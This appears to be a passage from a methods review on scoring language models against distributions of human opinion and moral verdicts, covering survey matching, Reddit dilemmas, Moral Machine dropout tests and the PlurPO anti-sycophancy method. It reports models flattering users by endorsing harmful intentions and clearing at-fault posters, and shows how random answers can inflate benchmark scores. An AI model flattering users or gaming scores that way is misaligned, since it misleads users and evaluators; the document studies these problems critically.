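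A simulation can also have a low distance but get the most popular answer wrong. On another question, people split 53% to 46% between the two main answers, with a few choosing a third. The simulation split 45% to 54%, so its total variation distance was only 0.08 even though it reversed the majority. Łajewska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rankings alongside distances. They did not study repeated runs or different prompts.

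The SimBench score, which they also report, builds in the baseline by rescaling total variation so that uniform answers get zero. Eight of the nine persona-simulation results on the three main surveys were negative, meaning they were worse than uniform answers.

A uniform baseline shows what a model can score without any knowledge of people's answers. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a reference point at the other end of the scale by measuring how closely people match each other. They assembled 258 cognitive science experiments, including some on moral judgement, and tested 50 models. Where they had enough individual human data, they split the participants into random halves and measured the distance between them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance between halves was 0.05 for text experiments, and the best model reached 0.10. Because the models'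 sampled answers varied very little, the researchers asked them to state percentages instead, so the 0.10 does not measure how much a model's own verdicts vary.

### Scoring the less popular answers

An overall distance between a model's answers and people's answers can hide how the model treats minority views. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a separate score for the tail, meaning every answer except the most popular one. They also separated questions on which one answer had more than 60% of human responses from those on which none did. Questions with no such majority made up 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs in their version of GlobalOpinionQA.

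Their method divides a country's population into demographic groups, has a model write several viewpoints for each group (about 88 in total per question and country), and averages the resulting answer distributions. Averaging tends to flatten a distribution, so a better match might come partly from added entropy. The researchers argue against this explanation because the tail score improved on divided questions, while predictions stayed about as concentrated as other methods' where people mostly agreed.

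That is useful evidence, but a uniform model can also do fairly well on a tail score. In the four-option example, the human shares outside the favourite are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. A uniform model gives each option a third, which is a total variation distance of only 0.17 from the human shares. A tail score therefore needs its own uniform baseline or shuffled-label control.

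### Training a model to match a survey

Developers can also train a model directly to reproduce the share of people who chose each survey answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with OpinionQA and a small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. The training used 70% of the questions and adjusted the model's probabilities for the answer letters to match the survey. On the 15% of questions kept for the final test, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the survey's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 after.

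Jo also tried changing only the temperature, which makes every distribution flatter or sharper without changing the order of the answers. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of the improvement from training. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance. Much of the improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't require changing which answers the model favours.

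The training objective is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who chose each answer. In one of Jo's examples, 53.8% of people call education spending a top priority for the federal government, 34% call it important but not a top priority, 8.2% call it a lower priority, and 3.9% say it should not increase. If answers were sampled from a perfectly trained model, each call would draw at random from these shares, and two calls would give the same answer only 41% of the time.

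In Jo's evaluation, training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic. Jo attributes this to connections between topics, though the model could also have learned to spread its answers better in general. The model also became less accurate and less certain on almost all the subjects shown from an exam benchmark with one right answer per question. Its free-form replies, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare, did not discernibly change, so someone who asks for an opinion in their own words may see little effect from the training. The evaluation does not test whether repeating or rewording a survey question changes the answer.

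Results from another training method, by Cao and colleagues, also depend on what the evaluator measures. Łajewska and colleagues reproduced the method on the World Values Survey and found that training reduced the total variation distance on 82.5% of questions. On 45.9% of those questions, the trained model's most likely answer still differed from the most common human answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues applied the method to four models. It reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance for Mistral-7B from 0.327 with ordinary prompting to 0.217, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.394 to 0.539.

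Wu, Chen and colleagues also ran their method three times on all 28,763 question-and-country pairs. The average distance had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 on each of their test sets. The benchmark score was therefore stable across runs, but a model that randomised its answer on every call would also have a stable average score.

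## Moral benchmarks on which more randomness can raise the score

Randomness can improve a model's score on some moral benchmarks. Two published evaluations show this with real models, one using everyday dilemmas from Reddit and the other using trolley problems, in which an out-of-control vehicle will kill one group or another.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

To build the Moral Dilemma Dataset, Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, dated July to December 2024. Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and might have memorized the verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each story without the forum's style and phrasing. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never flagged.

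The retelling also reduced a bias. On the original posts, models matched the commenters much better when over 90% of commenters supported the poster than when over 90% condemned the poster. The researchers attribute this gap to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user. On the retold versions, models matched the commenters about equally well in both cases.

They tested ten models, all now superseded, and a "council" that picks one of the ten at random for each call. The scores below are item-level errors, so lower is better.

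| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

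Every model scored better at temperature 1, by an average of 0.06. In their preprint, Russo and colleagues say they report the temperature 1 results because of "superior performance". But raising the temperature gives a model no new information about a dilemma. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, and at 1 it draws words according to their probabilities.

A model's probabilities may help show how contested a dilemma is. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares how people and models label emotions. It estimates a model's probabilities from repeated samples but does not claim that the samples simulate human disagreement. Results for each temperature are reported separately, so readers can see how much the setting matters.

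Russo and colleagues' prompt also asks for the verdict before the reason. A model that doesn't reason before answering will therefore draw a verdict at random and then write a justification for it. Two users could get opposite verdicts on the same story, each with a plausible explanation.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Russo and colleagues mainly found that models match people well when people agree, and worse the more they disagree. They measured consensus on a scale from 0.5, an even split, to 1, complete agreement, and divided the dilemmas into five groups of about 324. Where consensus was near 0.5, the average error was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council.

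Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the majority verdict has an error equal to the minority share. The table below shows the expected errors for this model, for a fair coin and for a per-call randomiser. It assumes 32 calls per dilemma (the average in the study) and an even spread of dilemmas within each group.

| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority verdict | Fair coin | Per-call randomiser |
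|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The majority model's error rises by 0.40 from the clearest group to the most contested one. The GPT models' error rises by at most 0.34, because it can't be below zero in the clearest group. The reported decline is therefore no steeper than we'd expect from the arithmetic, so on its own it isn't evidence that models understand contested dilemmas less well.

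The pattern reverses when the GPT models are compared with the majority model in each group. The GPT models did better than the majority model where people were most divided, and slightly worse on average in the other four groups. Their overall error of 0.25 and their error of 0.34 in the most contested group imply an average error of about 0.23 in the other four, where the majority model averages 0.20.

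A model that repeats one verdict has an error of at least 0.4 on each dilemma in the most contested group. The GPT models had an error of 0.34 on that group, so they could only have done this well by changing their answers between calls on at least some of the dilemmas. Over the whole dataset, a model that never changes its answer can't have an error below 0.25. No model got below that at temperature 0, and only o1, o3-mini and the council did at temperature 1.

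The coin's average of 0.26 is better than that of all seven models from developers other than OpenAI. It scores well on divisive dilemmas but very badly on clear ones. Russo and colleagues give stealing candy from a toddler as an example of something people already know is wrong, yet half of the coin's flips would count as approval.

The per-call randomiser scores better than every model in the study, and its remaining error of 0.06 comes only from the limited number of calls. But as on the seat question, it would contradict itself about half the time on the most contested dilemmas. Russo and colleagues argue, reasonably, that people need moral advice most in these divisive cases, which are also the cases where a model can raise its score most by changing its verdict.

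*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares people and language models on kidney allocation, argues that scoring a model's repeated answers against a population is the relevant comparison when a single system is queried repeatedly. That is a good reason to use the comparison for a simulated poll, but a weaker one for real allocation, because a hospital that randomised each decision could match public opinion on average while treating identical pairs of patients differently for no reason.

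### Sampling values to vary the verdicts

In Dynamic Moral Profiling, Russo and colleagues give a model sampled values. They first extracted 3,783 expressions of value from the reasons that people and models gave, and grouped them into 60 values, such as loyalty, privacy and forgiveness. They then estimated how often people invoke each value on each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, to keep the estimates for each topic fairly close to the overall frequencies. For each call, they drew a random profile, such as three values with different weights, and instructed the model to judge the dilemma entirely by it.

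The average error fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most contested dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The models' reasons also became more varied. Their ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of all the values they mentioned. For people, the equivalent figure was 35.2%.

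Varying the prompt was not enough to produce this gain. When the researchers drew profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, the results were no better than the existing baselines, so the more specific values seem to matter. A further control could give each model profiles from an unrelated topic, which would keep the variety but remove the connection with the dilemma.

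The error of 0.05 on the most contested dilemmas is surprisingly low, because even a perfect randomiser would average an error of about 0.07 there with 32 independent calls. The evaluation may have used more calls for this comparison, or averaged some results before taking the absolute difference.

A user who asks twice can still get opposite verdicts, as with a randomiser, but each verdict now comes with values that might explain it. An evaluator could test whether the values determine the verdict by running the same profile several times and checking whether the verdict changes.

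Because users often get only one reply, the published version also tests a variant that combines several profiles into one answer. One hundred participants each compared it with an ordinary answer on five dilemmas. They rated the combined answer higher for reflecting several reasonable perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but only slightly higher for usefulness, a difference that was not statistically significant. They preferred the combined answer 51.6% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 0.032, but a simple binomial test on 500 comparisons gives about 0.5, which is no evidence of a preference.

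### Adding noise to trolley problems

The second evaluation uses human data from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). They asked people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone, and collected about 40 million decisions. They then calculated nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, more lives over fewer, and humans over pets. Each preference is a difference between two probabilities, averaged over the other features of the scenarios, so 0 means no preference. For age, the chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing older ones.

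*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) turned these preferences into a score for models. The evaluator calculates the same nine preferences from a model's answers and measures their distance from the human ones:

distance = √Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is a human preference and mᵢ is the model's. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on 10,000 generated scenarios. Each preference is an average over many scenarios, so errors in individual scenarios can cancel out, as they do in a rate-matching score.

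Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used this distance to test whether making models less certain would bring them closer to people. They tested 32 open models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and added randomness through dropout, which sets a random selection of a model's attention weights to zero. These weights control how much each word influences the processing of another. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a model relying too heavily on particular connections. Kwon and colleagues left it on while the models answered, at rates of 5% and 10%.

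Dropout makes the model's calculation slightly different on each call, even when the prompt is the same. A higher temperature only makes less likely answers more common, but dropout can also change which answer is most likely.

At the 10% rate, 24 models moved closer to the human preferences, seven moved further away, and one stayed the same. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.16. Llama 3 70B was the closest model before and after, and its distance fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

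### Where the entropy increased

Kwon and colleagues also measured how dropout affected the models' uncertainty. They gave each model 1,000 scenarios for each of the nine preferences and recorded p, the probability of answering "Case 1" rather than "Case 2". With H(p) as the entropy of a two-way split, they calculated:

total entropy = H(average of p)  
conditional entropy = average of H(p)  
mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

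This split has the same form as Scherrer and colleagues' split between uncertainty within a wording and differences between wordings, with scenarios in place of wordings. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the model's answer is on a given scenario, and mutual information measures how much the answer varies between scenarios. A model that gives each case a 50% chance in every scenario has a total entropy of 1, all of it conditional. A model that answers "Case 1" with certainty in half the scenarios and "Case 2" with certainty in the rest also has a total entropy of 1, all of it mutual information.

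Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information, while conditional entropy barely changed. Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to give judgements that moved closer to people's.

Kwon and colleagues interpret the improvement as a reduction in overconfidence. But lower confidence about individual scenarios should have raised conditional entropy, which did not rise on average. The rise in mutual information might mean that the scenario had more influence on the answers. It could also come from dropout, because the formulas have no separate term for the random choice of weights. If the evaluator runs each scenario only once, they can't distinguish a change caused by dropout from one caused by the scenario.

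Suppose the random choice of weights alone determines whether a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, with equal chances. Over many scenarios, the total entropy is 1, the conditional entropy is 0.29 and the mutual information is 0.71, even though the scenarios have no effect on the answers. This model would contradict itself half the time if asked about the same scenario twice.

Running each scenario many times would separate the two sources. With Y for the answer, X for the scenario and Z for the random choice of weights,

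I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

The first term on the right is the influence of the scenario. The second is the extra variation that dropout causes when the scenario stays the same.

### Less overconfidence or just noise

The rival explanation is that random noise brings many models closer to people simply by weakening all their preferences. If coin flips replace a share λ of a model's answers, each preference m shrinks to (1 − λ)m. The table shows the effect of replacing a third of the answers when the human preference for sparing the young is 0.49.

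| Model's preference | After noise | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Noise moves a model closer to the human preference if the model favours sparing the young too strongly or favours sparing the old, but further away if its preference for sparing the young is too weak. Across all nine preferences, a small amount of noise reduces the distance whenever Σ mᵢ² is greater than Σ hᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ is the model's preference and hᵢ is the human one.

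Some of the results fit this explanation. The ten models that started more than 1.5 away from people moved 0.31 closer on average, compared with 0.07 for the other 22, although the first group had more room to improve. Kwon and colleagues report that dropout could worsen the match on age and species. People's preferences on these are among their strongest, so weakening the same preferences in a model is more likely to worsen the match. In Qwen3-8B, dropout reduced biases involving fitness, gender and social status, as noise would.

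But the same model also provides evidence against the noise explanation. Adding dropout reversed Qwen3-8B's preference from saving fewer people to saving more, whereas replacing answers with coin flips can only shrink a preference toward zero.

A small blind test on Qwen3-1.7B is harder to interpret. Three people answered 100 questions, and the mean squared error between their averaged choices and the model's answers fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout. If the researchers used the model's individual choices, 0.263 is better than coin flips, which would average at least 0.28. If they used its probabilities, a constant 50% would have done better, with an error of 0.25 or lower.

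An easy test could separate the two explanations. The evaluator would replace a growing share of each model's original answers with coin flips, until two calls agreed as often as they do with dropout. If the distance from people fell as much as it did with dropout, noise would be enough to explain the improvement. If dropout still gave a better match, it must have changed the model's preferences in some more useful way. The evaluator should also report the distance for answers chosen entirely by coin flip, which is √Σ hᵢ². If age is the weakest of people's three strongest preferences, this distance is at least 0.85, so Llama 3 70B without dropout was already closer to people than coin flips would be.

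Another test would be to look at individual scenarios. If a model had become less overconfident, its answers should vary more where people disagree and stay consistent where they agree, whereas coin flips would disturb its answers to both kinds of scenario equally. Kwon and colleagues say that models should ideally learn uncertainty from their training data, and warn that extra variance may be undesirable in high-stakes decisions. But training doesn't guarantee the right kind of uncertainty. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made models express more indecision, although they still didn't fully match people on when to be undecided.

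## An advice benchmark that a coin flip would partly pass

Coin flips also do well on part of a benchmark for personal advice. The benchmark measures social sycophancy, which means approving of what users have done more readily than other people would. Such approval can affect how users behave afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends, than those whose chatbot had instructions to disapprove.

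In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present PlurPO, a training method that makes models side with users less often. One of their targets is for models to endorse users as often as people do, which is about half the time in their data. They recognised that a model answering at random might do well on their tests, and they published a check for this.

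### How PlurPO works

Training starts from a message about a conflict. A frozen copy of the model lists the people other than the user whom the advice could affect, and keeps the three most relevant. In the paper's example, a user wants an AI to write their conference reviews, and the three are the researchers who wrote the papers under review, the area chair who oversees the reviewing, and the user's partner.

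The model then writes ten candidate replies. Some answer the message directly, some take the viewpoint of one of the three people, and others respond to a third-person retelling. This variety matters because the model's default replies approve of the user, and training requires some critical ones.

Next, the frozen copy plays the user and each of the three people, and decides whether each would accept or veto each reply. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that all four accept over replies that at least one vetoes. In the first cycle, the simulated people vetoed about 84% of openly critical replies and 85% of openly approving ones, so they were not simply rejecting approval. The process runs three times, and a final round then discourages the model from answering as if it were a character in the user's story.

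### The four test sets and a coin's scores

The researchers trained a separate model for each of four test sets and evaluated it on 1,000 new prompts:

- Advice questions are general requests for advice, each with one human reply from Reddit or a professional columnist. The model should endorse users as often as the human replies do.
- Harmful intentions are statements about doing something harmful, such as cheating on a partner. The model should never endorse them.
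- Forum posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, and the top-rated reply supplies the correct verdict. The main score is the share of posters at fault whom the model clears.
- Paired conflicts tell the same story from two opposing sides, a test that builds on *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The model should blame one narrator and clear the other, and the main score is the share of pairs in which it clears both.

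On the first two sets, another language model classifies whether each reply explicitly endorses what the user did, explicitly criticises it, or does neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the total number of endorsements and criticisms.

The table gives average results for four fairly small open models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.1 8B. The last column shows the expected score of a fair coin that endorses or clears the user half the time. The first row is in percentage points, and the other rows are percentages. The target is zero in every row.

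| Test set | What the score measures | Before PlurPO | After PlurPO | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | Gap from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmful intentions | Harmful actions endorsed | 34.4 | 3.4 | 50 |
| Forum posts | Posters at fault whom the model clears | 75.0 | 34.1 | 50 |
| Paired conflicts | Pairs with both narrators cleared | 62.9 | 26.6 | 25 |

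A coin flip would meet the target on the advice questions. People endorsed the user in 49.6% of the replies that took a stance, so a coin is expected to land 0.4 points away. Qwen3-8B, the model that the paper examines most closely, went from 82.6% to 48.6% after training, which is 1.0 point away. The human rate is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.0 is too small to be meaningful, and the score gives no reason to prefer the trained model to the coin.

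A coin flip can partly pass because the advice score is a rate-matching score, so it ignores which users the model endorsed. A fair coin also scores well because the target happens to be close to half. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, using a different model as the judge, put the human rate at 39% on the collection these questions come from. A fair coin would miss that target by 11 points, but a coin weighted to endorse 39% of users would hit it, and a coin could be weighted to match any other target rate.

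A coin does as well as PlurPO on the paired conflicts, though it doesn't meet the target. A separate coin flip for each narrator would clear both in 25% of pairs (½ × ½), blame both in another 25%, and give the opposite verdicts that the test requires in the remaining 50%. The paper describes Qwen3-8B's rates of clearing both and blaming both as comparable. If each was near the four-model average of 26.6%, the trained model gave opposite verdicts in about 47% of pairs, slightly less often than a coin. PlurPO clearly reduced the tendency to side with whoever was speaking, but this score can't show that the model had learned to tell which narrator was at fault.

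On the forum posts, the coin does worse than PlurPO but better than the models before training. This score counts only one kind of error, which is clearing posters who were at fault. A coin weighted to blame 66% of posters would clear 34% of those at fault, the same as PlurPO, but it would also wrongly blame 66% of the others. For any coin, these two error rates add up to 100%, so a model shows some judgement only if its two rates add up to less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report both. PlurPO blamed more innocent posters than the untrained model did, but it had a higher F1, averaged over the two verdicts, than any other method they tested. They did not test a coin.

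On harmful intentions, the target is zero endorsement, so a coin flip does about as badly as untrained Qwen3-8B, which endorsed 52.3%. But a model that criticises everybody would score perfectly. PlurPO trains a separate model for each test set, so a fair comparison could also use a separate rule for each. Flipping a coin on advice questions and blaming the user everywhere else would give nearly perfect scores in all four rows. The paper's additional measures of excessive criticism would reveal this on the forum posts and paired conflicts, but not on the harmful intentions, where approval is never the right answer.

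### Reaching the human rate by adjusting a setting

PlurPO does not train on human verdicts, but the researchers chose its settings by comparing the results with human replies. One setting controls how strongly training raises the probability of the preferred replies, in addition to favouring them over the vetoed ones. On a separate set of advice questions, increasing this setting from 0 to 0.8 lowered Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate from 80% to 33%. The researchers chose 0.5, which gave a rate of 57%, compared with 53% for humans. Higher values made the model speak as a character in the story more often.

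The endorsement rate on advice questions also depended on the number of training cycles. It was 83% after the first cycle, 70% after the second and 45% after the third. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that further training would keep lowering it, because acceptance by simulated people is only a stand-in for good advice. A rate that falls from 83% to 45% has to pass the human rate on the way, whether or not the model is learning which users deserve support. The chosen settings also worked on new questions, but again only as measured by an average rate.

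The researchers say they did not compare the model with the human reply to each question because those replies come largely from non-experts, whose individual judgements may be poor advice. Together, though, they say the replies indicate how often people endorse someone in the user's position. This is a good reason not to treat one stranger's reply as the correct answer. It would be a weaker reason if the evaluator collected many replies to each question and could compare the model's verdicts with the whole spread of opinion on that question.

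Their attempts to use the individual replies went badly. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that took the same stance as the human reply to the same question. By the third round, the model ranked every training pair correctly, but its endorsement rate on new questions rose from 82.6% to 89.4%.

In another experiment, an automatic search looked for a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to bring the model's average endorsement rate close to 51.3%, the human rate on a separate set of questions. The search scored each prompt as 1 minus the distance between the model's rate and the human rate, and found none better than the original. A prompt that made the model endorse a random half of users would have scored 0.987.

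### Agreement within and between prompts

The check for random answers uses 250 prompts from each test set. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt from the PlurPO model and had a judge label them. Let pᵢ be the share of usable labels on prompt i that endorse or clear the user, and let p̄ be the average of these shares. The researchers then calculated:

agreement within prompts = average of [pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²]  
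agreement between prompts = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

The first is retest agreement, averaged over prompts. The second is the chance that replies to two different prompts get the same label. Expanding the squares and subtracting gives

gap = 2 × (average of pᵢ² − p̄²) = 2 × variance of pᵢ

The gap therefore measures how much the endorsement rate differs from prompt to prompt. The calculation is the same as the earlier split between within-user and between-user variation, with prompts in place of users. The table shows results for PlurPO and a simulated fair coin, with gaps in percentage points.

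| Test set | PlurPO, within | PlurPO, between | PlurPO, gap | Coin, within | Coin, between | Coin, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intentions | 0.967 | 0.924 | 4.3 | 0.568 | 0.500 | 6.8 |
| Advice questions | 0.886 | 0.513 | 37.4 | 0.677 | 0.501 | 17.7 |
| Forum posts | 0.757 | 0.574 | 18.2 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 5.0 |
| Paired conflicts | 0.775 | 0.512 | 26.4 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 5.0 |

High agreement within prompts doesn't by itself show that a model's answers depend on the question. A model that criticises every user has an agreement of 1 both within and between prompts, so the gap is zero. On the advice questions, PlurPO's agreement is 0.886 within prompts and only 0.513 between them. Its answers were therefore fairly stable and depended on the question, which would not be true of a fair coin or a model that always gives the same answer.

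The gap alone can also mislead. A small gap is desirable on harmful intentions, because every prompt should get the same criticism. PlurPO's gap there is smaller than the coin's, and its high agreement both within and between prompts shows that almost every prompt got it.

### Why the coin seems to agree with itself

A fair coin's answers don't depend on the prompt, so its true agreement within prompts is 0.5 on every test set and its true gap is zero. The table still shows agreement of up to 0.677 and a gap of up to 17.7 points for the coin, because the calculation uses observed shares from a few labels instead of the true probabilities.

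Suppose a prompt has n usable labels and a true endorsement probability of p. The observed share varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, and squaring it adds that variance to the result. The same happens with the share of criticisms, so on average

estimated agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)/n

For a fair coin, this is 0.5 + 0.5/n. With ten usable labels it is 0.55, and the table has 0.551 for the forum posts and paired conflicts. On the advice questions, only about 28% of PlurPO's replies took an explicit stance, leaving about 2.8 usable labels out of ten. The formula then gives 0.68, which is close to the 0.677 in the table but not exact, because the number of usable labels varies from prompt to prompt.

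Squaring a share is like drawing a label from the sample, putting it back and drawing again. One time in n, the second draw picks the same label, which agrees with itself. With only one usable label, the estimated agreement is therefore always 1. Agreement between prompts doesn't have this error, because different prompts share no labels, so the gap includes the whole error.

The remedy is to count only pairs of different labels. If a prompt has a endorsements and b criticisms, with n = a + b, then

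agreement = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For six endorsements and four criticisms, adding the squares of the shares gives 0.52, but counting matching pairs gives 42/90 = 0.47. *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2023) traces the pair-counting formula to a 1949 letter by the statistician Edward Simpson. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species, and it gives the right answer on average for any sample of two or more. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to language models, using five runs for each prompt.

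Small samples distort other measures of consistency too. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) studies how often a model gives the less frequent of its two answers to a yes/no question. For a fair coin the true rate is 0.5, but ten flips give an average of only 0.38, because one side usually leads by chance. Nowak therefore recommends a rough balance between the number of prompts and the number of calls per prompt. PlurPO's check used 2,500 calls on each test set, with ten calls for each of 250 prompts. For the same total, the formula gives about 31 prompts with 80 calls each. An evaluator who counts pairs has less need for this balance, because the average error is zero even with two calls per prompt.

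### How often the forum verdicts change

PlurPO's agreement figures contain the same error, so they are slightly too high. We can roughly correct them using the coin column. On the forum posts, the measured disagreement rate between pairs of coin flips is 0.449 instead of the true 0.5. Scaling up PlurPO's disagreement rate of 0.243 by the same factor gives 0.27. This correction assumes that prompts with few usable labels vary about as much as the rest, so it is less certain for the advice questions.

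| Test set | Reported agreement within prompts | Corrected agreement | Share of variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intentions | 0.967 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Advice questions | 0.886 | 0.82 | 64% |
| Forum posts | 0.757 | 0.73 | 36% |
| Paired conflicts | 0.775 | 0.75 | 49% |

Even without the correction, about a quarter of repeated pairs of judgements on the forum posts disagree. A person who submits the same story twice therefore has roughly a one in four chance of being told once that they were in the wrong and once that they were not. People were more consistent than this in the studies of kidney allocation and sacrificial dilemmas, although those tasks were quite different from judging a forum post.

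The last column shows the share of variation in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. For the forum posts it is only 36%, so more of the variation comes from repeating the same story than from changing the story. PlurPO's agreement between prompts implies that it gave one of the two verdicts about 69% of the time. This is part of the reason the share is low, because it leaves less room for verdicts to differ between posts.

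An agreement of 0.73 could come from very different models. One might give its usual verdict 84% of the time on every post. Another might give the same verdict every time on 46% of posts and choose between two verdicts with equal probability on the other 54%. The second model would be much safer to use if its developers could identify the unstable posts, because it could then warn those users that its verdict varies. A chart of the individual pᵢ values would show this difference between the models, which the average hides.

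### Stable verdicts can still be arbitrary

The consistency check shows that PlurPO doesn't pick its verdicts at random on each call, but not that it endorses the right users. A model could flip one coin for each prompt, store the result, and give the same verdict whenever that prompt came up again. Its agreement would be 1 within prompts and 0.5 between them, a gap of 50 points, which is better than PlurPO's on every test set. It would also endorse half of all users and so meet the target on the advice questions, even though its verdicts wouldn't depend on what anyone did.

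Evidence from factual questions also suggests caution about treating consistency as a sign of good judgement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports 265,000 samples on difficult science and mathematics questions. A model's most common answer was more likely to be right when its repeated answers to a question agreed more, but the relationship was weak (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). The most consistent of the leading models gave highly consistent answers in 77% of its results on the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

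The stored coin would fail on harmful intentions, because it would endorse half of them, and on the forum posts, because its two error rates would still add up to 100%. On the advice questions, it would pass both the endorsement-rate and consistency checks. An evaluator could detect it there by collecting perhaps 20 human replies to each question and calculating the item-level error. The stored coin's error would average about 0.5, far higher than a sensible model's on questions where people mostly agree.

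## Hedged answers and how they are counted

PlurPO's consistency scores on the advice questions came from only about 28% of its replies. The evaluators excluded the rest because those replies took no explicit stance on what the user had done. Exclusion is one way to handle hedges, which are responses that take no side, give both sides without a verdict, or decline to judge. A model can appear to match people perfectly or hardly at all depending on how hedges are treated.

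### Three scores for the same replies

Suppose a model answers the airline seat question 100 times. It hedges in 80 replies, says "acceptable" in 12 and says "not acceptable" in 8. An evaluator could drop the hedges, count each as half a vote for each verdict, or treat them as a third answer. The last method needs human figures that include undecided people, so suppose 57 people in 100 say "acceptable", 38 say "not acceptable" and 5 can't decide. Those with an opinion still split 60/40.

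| Treatment of hedges | Model's shares | Human shares | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 0 |
| Half a vote for each verdict | 52, 48 | 60, 40 | 0.08 |
| Third answer | 12, 8, 80 | 57, 38, 5 | 0.75 |

If the evaluator drops the hedges, the model gets a perfect score, but it is based on only 20 replies, and the standard error of the model's share rises from about 5 percentage points to 11. Counting each hedge as half a vote for each side pulls every model towards 50/50. A model that always hedged would be 0.1 away from people under this rule, the same as a fair coin. It would be 0.95 away if hedges counted as a third answer, and would have no score if the evaluator dropped them.

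Counting hedges as answers also raises measured consistency. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 agree 52% of the time. With hedges included, two random replies agree 66% of the time, mostly because both are hedges.

### What the advice scores leave out

The endorsement rate counts only explicit endorsements and criticisms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had their language-model judge sort the remaining replies into neutral ones and implicit endorsements, which give advice that builds on the user's action without saying it was right. Untrained Qwen3-8B took an explicit stance in 11.5% of its replies, so its endorsement rate of 82.6% is based on 115 replies out of 1,000. The human rate is based on 383 replies, which may answer largely different questions.

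The published rates are enough to work out roughly what the other replies were:

| Source of replies | Explicitly endorse | Implicitly endorse | Neutral | Criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 84.6% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| PlurPO | 13.7% | 66.2% | 5.6% | 14.5% |

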